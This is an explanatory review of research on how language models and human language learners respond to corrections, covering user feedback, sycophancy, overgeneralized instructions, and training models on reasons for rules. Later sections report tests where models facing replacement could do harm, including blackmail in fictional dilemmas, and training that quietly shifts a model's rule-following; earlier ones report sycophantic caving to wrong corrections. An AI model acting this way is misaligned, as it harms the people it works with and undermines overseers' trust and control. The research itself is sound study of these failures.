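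Xi and colleagues therefore first trained the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, then also rewarded it for good revisions. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with a critic rewarded only for revisions, and 58.4% with the new critic. The new critic's verdicts were right 85% of the time, compared with 71% for the other.

### What users write

Outside the laboratory, the critic is usually someone who wanted an answer and didn't get it. For their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 conversations from a public chatbot site, all of which continued past the first answer. They found feedback in 77 of them, 101 instances in all:

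| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something the answer should have contained | 24 |
| Said it was wrong and gave information about the error or the fix | 18 |
| Said only that it was wrong | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

People most often respond to an error by rephrasing their question without mentioning the error, so the model has to infer that its first answer was unsatisfactory. Logs from 2019 of an older chatbot contained less than half as much negative feedback, even though the bot made plenty of errors. People may therefore correct a chatbot more when they expect it to understand.

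Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examined 34 randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a count of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only about 4% contained any. Conversations that end after one answer can't contain feedback, which may account for part of the gap. Software also misses much of the feedback. In the hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained it.

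Much of the feedback users do write is vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and identified four obstacles to giving useful feedback. Users may not share an understanding of the task with the chatbot, may be unable to check its answer, may struggle to put the problem into words, and may not know how much detail to give. When 20 people tried an interface built to reduce these obstacles, they gave more and better feedback than they did in ordinary ChatGPT.

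### Whether users' remarks improve the answer

The 2024 study also trained models on answers that users had praised. An evaluator preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the originals had no training in conversation, so training on almost any reasonable set of chats might have improved them. Praise is also a risky signal, because *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that some users praised a model for complying with harmful requests, to encourage it to continue.

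The same study tested whether the content of complaints is useful. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 requests whose first answers had drawn complaints, either from the request alone or after also reading the old answer and the complaint. Two small models then learned to give the new answers to the original requests. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and more precise requests from real users:

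| Training on ChatGPT logs | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints in training improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones, where Vicuna did worse than before training. One suggested reason is that complaints often add something the user hadn't said earlier, and a model trained to guess unstated wishes may pay less attention to precise instructions.

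Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the scoring instead. They took 1,000 real complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and had two models revise the criticized answers with and without the complaint. The large model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved 89% of the issues with the complaint and 70% without it. The small model, Qwen3-8B, resolved 53% with it and 26% without it.

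These figures are rough. A judge model counted an issue as resolved if the revision did what the user had asked, which favours the revisions written with the complaint available. People who checked its decisions on the real complaints agreed with it only weakly (kappa 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

A second experiment is more reliable, because the researchers knew what was wrong. They had a model plant a single error in good answers to difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics. One kind of planted error removed a condition from a database command, so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Here the judge's decisions agreed well with people's, with a kappa of 0.81. The share of errors fixed depended on how much the feedback said:

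| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The weaker model gained far more than the stronger one from being told how to fix the error. The stronger model could find most of the errors on its own, so it matters less if a user writes only "that's wrong" without explaining the fix.

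But the judges often failed to recognize the better answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out real cases in which only the revision written with the complaint had resolved the issue. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision over the other in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Improvements in style seemed to sway its choices. This could explain why earlier research found so little benefit in complaints, but the 2026 study didn't train any models, so the poor WildBench scores may still reflect real harm.

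### Giving in to a wrong correction

Models also accept corrections they should reject, which is known as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) added "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong, to questions that open models could answer. When the sentence came with the question, the models adopted the wrong answer 12% to 52% of the time. When it came as a reply to their answer, they adopted it 61% to 100% of the time. Even "Are you sure?" made them abandon more than half of the right answers they were least certain of, and 6% to 52% of the ones they were most certain of.

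Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) showed models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem and a message from the student insisting it was wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed the solution only 56.5% of the time, and every proprietary model did better. The models differed more in this than in their ability to solve the problems. *FIGS* (2026) found that eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic in longer conversations. Telling them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made cold or paternalistic replies more common.

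The tests in which models resist good corrections differ from those in which they accept bad ones. In the ten-round experiments, the critic hid the answer and the model had to work it out, while a user who says "I think the answer is X" gives the model an answer to copy. But copying can't explain all the results, since "Are you sure?" also changes answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rarely corrected its failed mathematics answers even when Zhang and colleagues told it the right result.

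The cost of giving in depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a user challenges every answer of a model with accuracy $a$. If the model abandons a share $r$ of its right answers and fixes a share $w$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,w-a\,r$$

If a model that is right 90% of the time abandons a tenth of its right answers when challenged, it loses 9 percentage points of accuracy and has to fix 90% of its wrong answers to make up the loss. A model that is right half the time and abandons the same share has to fix only 10%. Models therefore need to become harder to talk out of an answer as they become more accurate.

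Tests that count only the right answers a model abandons can't show whether it strikes this balance. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) also count the wrong answers it corrects. *Room to Reconsider* finds that the result depends on how much the model may write before it answers. If it has room to reason, even a challenge with no information can help it correct itself. But *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated feedback and reconsideration steps made models give in more, and that more capable models sometimes drifted further.

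### Laboratory tests and chat logs

In most of the revision experiments, the model gets feedback only after a wrong answer, and the critic knows what a correct answer looks like. These experiments can measure how well a model uses a sound correction, but they can't detect a model that would accept any correction. Conversely, a model that ignored every user would get a perfect score on sycophancy tests that use only unjustified objections.

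Chat logs contain both good and bad corrections in the proportions users make them, but the studies above sorted users' remarks by form or relevance without checking whether the user was right. The proportion affects how a model should respond. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, they would make 6 justified objections and 4.5 unjustified ones, so the model should check its answer again before accepting or rejecting a correction. Logs also leave out errors that users noticed but didn't mention before leaving.

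## Corrections applied too widely

A learner can also overgeneralize a sound correction, applying it where it doesn't belong. For example, a chatbot told to leave emojis out of emails to a user's boss might also leave them out of messages to friends, where the user may still want them. People overgeneralize too. In Ekiert and di Gennaro's experiment, learners became more accurate on the two uses of English articles that the researchers had corrected, but possibly less accurate on others.

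There is little direct evidence from people, because most experiments test learners only where the corrected form belongs. Researchers have paid more attention to the related question of how correction can teach a learner where a rule stops applying.

### Leading learners into the error

In French, most adjectives form the comparative with "plus", but "better" is "meilleur", not "plus bon". Tomasello and Herron (1988), in *Down the Garden Path*, taught eight such exceptions to 39 students in an introductory college course. In the garden-path lessons, the teacher gave regular examples until students had picked up the rule, then asked for a form that was an exception to it. When they said "plus bon", the teacher wrote it on the board and corrected it. In the other lessons, the teacher told students the form was an exception before anyone could get it wrong. A spring class learned some of the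 exceptions by each method, and an autumn class learned each exception by the other method.

A year later, Tomasello and Herron's *Feedback for Language Transfer Errors* (1989) used the same design for eight errors that English speakers carry over into French. For example, thirty-two students translated sentences in which "to know" is "savoir". They then either mistranslated one that needs "connaître" or heard in advance that French differs from English here.

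In both experiments, students did significantly better on the garden-path items in all three tests during the course. Tomasello and Herron suggest that the correction led students to compare their own version with the right one, and that the surprise may have made them curious about the difference.

Beck and Eubank (1991), in *Acquisition Theory and Experimental Design*, urged caution, objecting among other things that nobody had tested the students beforehand, that each test had only one question on each error, and that one of the researchers taught the course. Kim, in *The Comparative Fallacy in SLA Literature*, adds that students who filled in the blanks correctly may only have memorized the exceptions. The missing pretest matters less than it might, because a stronger class would have raised the scores for both kinds of lesson.

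Ellis, Rosszell and Takashima (1994), in an article also called *Down the Garden Path*, report two attempts to repeat the result with Japanese adults learning English. Neither found a significant advantage for garden-path lessons, and the researchers conclude that the original results were most likely spurious.

That conclusion is too strong. Rosszell taught 23 adults that "seldom" at the start of a sentence changes the word order, as in "Seldom does she go". Students who heard about the exception in advance averaged 3.8 out of 4 on the later test, so the garden-path group, which averaged 3.5, had almost no room to outscore them.

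Takashima gave 61 students a harder test, in which they had to reject sentences like "Hanako explained his friend the issue", which wrongly follow the pattern of "Hanako gave his friend a ride". Out of five such sentences, the garden-path class rejected an average of 1.9 before the lesson and 3.5 after it, while the class warned in advance went from 2.5 to 2.8. The article compares only the final scores. When each student's improvement is calculated from the scores printed in the article, the difference between the classes is at the edge of statistical significance, though the garden-path class also had more room to improve.

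The individual scores also show some signs of overgeneralization. After the lesson, 14 of the 33 warned students accepted more wrong sentences than before, as did 6 of the 28 in the garden-path class. Both lessons began with "give" and other verbs that allow the pattern, and some students may have extended it to "explain" despite the teaching. Students at this level also judge sentences inconsistently, so part of the decline may be due to chance.

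All of these experiments test whether it helps to make the mistake oneself. They can't show what the correction or the explanation contributed, because garden-path students got both. (So did the learners in most of the experiments behind Lyster and Saito's average for explicit correction.)

An experiment by Susanne Carroll and Merrill Swain, which Kim summarizes, is more informative about explanation. They gave 100 Spanish-speaking adults one of four kinds of feedback, or none, on sentences like Takashima's. All four corrected groups did better than the uncorrected one, both soon afterwards and a week later. The learners who heard the rule did considerably better than the other three corrected groups.

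### One-sentence instructions

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured how far a language model overgeneralizes from verbal feedback and developed a method to reduce the problem. They collected 100 one-sentence instructions, half written by themselves and half by GPT-4, each meant for some situations only. GPT-4 then wrote requests to which each instruction applied, and others that merely resembled them. Unrelated requests came from an existing collection. One instruction was to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone:

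| Kind of request | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "How can I implement backprop in Python?" | The answer changes |
| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | The answer stays as it was |
| Out-of-scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | The answer stays as it was |

The model, Mistral-7B, answered all the requests. For in-scope requests, it also revised its answer to follow the instruction. The researchers' method, C3PO, trains the model on all of this material at once by minimizing

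$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}})+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}})+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

The last two terms are ordinary fine-tuning on the model's original answers, so they grow if the model starts to answer near-scope or out-of-scope requests differently. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much this counts. The first term is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another:

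$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the revised answer and $y^-$ is the original. $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revised answer gains probability relative to the original. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from $\pi_0$.

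DPO can push a model beyond the revisions it learns from. Stephan and colleagues show that the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)^{1-\beta}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi^+$ is the model when it revises its answers. Suppose it leaves out emojis 20% of the time by default and 80% of the time when revising. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the two kinds of answer get weights of 0.8² / 0.2 = 3.2 and 0.2² / 0.8 = 0.05, so the trained model leaves emojis out about 98% of the time. That is welcome in an email to the boss. But the formula covers only in-scope requests, and DPO by itself does nothing to keep the other answers as they were.

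To measure the results, GPT-4 or a simple rule compared each new answer with the original on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the new answer follows the instruction much better. Adherence is the average for in-scope requests. Unwanted change is the average size of the difference, in either direction, for the other requests. The overall score gives them equal weight:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{adherence}+1-\text{unwanted change}}{2}$$

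C3PO scores (0.563 + 1 − 0.150) / 2 = 0.7065, compared with (0.677 + 1 − 0.503) / 2 = 0.587 for placing the instruction in the model's input.

| Method | Adherence | Unwanted change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the input | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.6005 |
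| The same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.4045 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.7065 |

DPO alone did worse than a model that ignored every instruction, which would score 0.5. Leaving out the two restraining terms more than tripled the unwanted change. It also lowered adherence, perhaps because the training damaged the model's answers in general. Placing the instruction in the input gave the best adherence, but the overall score was not much better than that of ignoring every instruction. The input also asked the model to apply the instruction only where relevant, and Mistral-7B was poor at judging relevance. Having the model reason about relevance first halved the unwanted change but also reduced adherence by about 40%.

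The equal weighting probably overstates how well the less restrained methods perform. Few of a person's requests are for emails to their boss, so for a narrow instruction, changes to other responses matter more in daily use than they do in the score.

C3PO also depends on GPT-4 to infer what the user meant. If GPT-4 treats an email to the boss's assistant as in scope, the method trains the model to apply the correction to such emails, and the user never sees that interpretation.

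### Remembered preferences

Many assistants now save what users tell them and add it to later conversations. Models much stronger than Mistral-7B, which is old and small, still have trouble deciding when a saved note applies.

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, gave eight current models the same preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which called for using the preference. In one of their 1,227 pairs, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market stall. In the second situation, the user's wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. The models either chose among four prepared replies or wrote their own:

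| Model | Right choice in both situations | Right written answer in both | Preference used in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The other four models fell between these extremes. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the prepared replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it advised the user to skip the urn and buy coffee later at another shop.

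A person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with that advice, so some of the failures are debatable. Two people who checked 200 pairs agreed almost perfectly about when the preference applied, but they read revised versions, not the ones the models had seen. The figures also leave out answers that covered both possibilities, such as recommending one thing if the user is alone and another in company, even though such an answer could be good for a real user.

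Knowing that a preference is on topic isn't enough to decide whether to apply it. When Lu and colleagues had a classifier judge relevance from the preference and the request, it marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. The coffee preference, for example, is equally relevant to both coffee questions, but the situations differ in what the user can afford.

Telling the models that a preference can be true but not apply helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra then used the preference in both written answers 54.0% of the time, down from 71.0%, and got both right in 26.8% of pairs. When choosing among prepared replies, Claude Opus 5 wrongly followed the preference 3.6% of the time, down from 11.5%. But seven of the eight models also used the preference less often where it applied, the same trade-off that Stephan and colleagues found.

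More elaborate memory can make the problem worse. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for irrelevant personal details, repetition and flattery. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with simple retrieval of past remarks, and 40.5 with MemU, a system that summarizes them. Part of this drop was inevitable because a model without memory has nothing to misapply, but that doesn't explain the gap between the two memory systems. MemU may have scored lower because a summary can keep a correction such as "no emojis" but leave out the email that prompted it.

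### Training on the reason for a rule

Explanations help students mainly with new questions, and research suggests that reasons also affect how far a model extends what it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents, then on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained that these preferences come from valuing affordable things, and the second's that they come from valuing American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

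The cheese examples fit both explanations, so only the documents could determine which one the model extended. A developer would call the result good generalization if they wanted those political opinions, but overgeneralization if they only wanted advice about cheese. In the second case, stating the explanation that led to those opinions would have made the overgeneralization worse.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a document containing the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules instead, at about the same length as the version with reasons. They trained models on text about each version and then on examples. In the test, a model managing a company's email discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules.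 Reasons worked better than subrules at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify the harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested reasons within the examples themselves. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it did something harmful, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas:

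| Training examples | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Right actions in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Right actions, with reasoning about values | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | About 1% |

The advice did best, even though it differed most from the test and used a tenth as much text as the examples in the two rows above it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles. The reasoned examples came from a model with extra instructions, so they may have been better in ways besides including reasons.

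These models learned from documents and good examples, not from replies to their own errors. The results apply to corrections only if giving a reason works the same way after a mistake, which is plausible but untested here.

### When examples contradict the reason

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) found that examples easily override stated principles. The models in the study had to choose a crew for a trading voyage. Some were first trained on documents about following a charter of seven rules, others on documents about maximizing profit. All were then trained on 8,192 example choices that fit both principles.

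When the two principles later conflicted, the GLM-4.5-Air model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it what it had learned would not have revealed the change.

The documents' benefit also carried over only partly to rules that the final training examples didn't demonstrate. In a separate test, those examples demonstrated five of the seven rules. On the other two, the documents about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's success from 19% to 53%, and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains were even smaller when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with descriptions.

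The type of training also mattered. In another model, Gemma 4, the charter documents raised rule-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of choices. With reasoning switched on, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose profit.

An expert who explains a rule but sometimes approves answers that break it may therefore teach the exceptions instead of the rule. However, the 2% in this experiment all went in the same direction, and random mistakes might do less damage.

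### What to add to a correction

A corrector can limit the scope of "Don't use emojis" in three ways, and each leaves different cases open:

| Addition | Example | A case it settles | A case it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | "This is for emails to my boss." | An email to a friend | A text message to the boss |
| Near miss | "They're fine in emails to my team." | An email to a teammate | An email to a client |
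| Reason | "My boss finds them unprofessional." | A text message to the boss | An email to a client |

A speaker can start by stating when a correction applies, but this isn't always enough. Stephan and colleagues tested instructions meant for particular situations, and Mistral-7B still applied them elsewhere. The speaker also has to foresee what will come up, and the coffee drinker probably wouldn't think to add "unless my wristband is nearly empty".

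A near miss shows the learner a case just outside the boundary of where a correction applies. For someone learning English, an example is "You can give someone a ride, but you can't explain someone the issue." C3PO trained on hundreds of near misses for each instruction, always together with unrelated requests, so its results don't show how much the near misses contributed or whether one would be enough. Adding one takes little effort, however, and is most useful where the learner would otherwise be likely to make a mistake.

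A reason can cover cases that nobody listed, but it can also extend a correction further than the speaker wants. If the boss finds emojis unprofessional, a cautious assistant might remove them from every work email. Adding the near miss about the team would prevent that, though it would make the correction one sentence longer.
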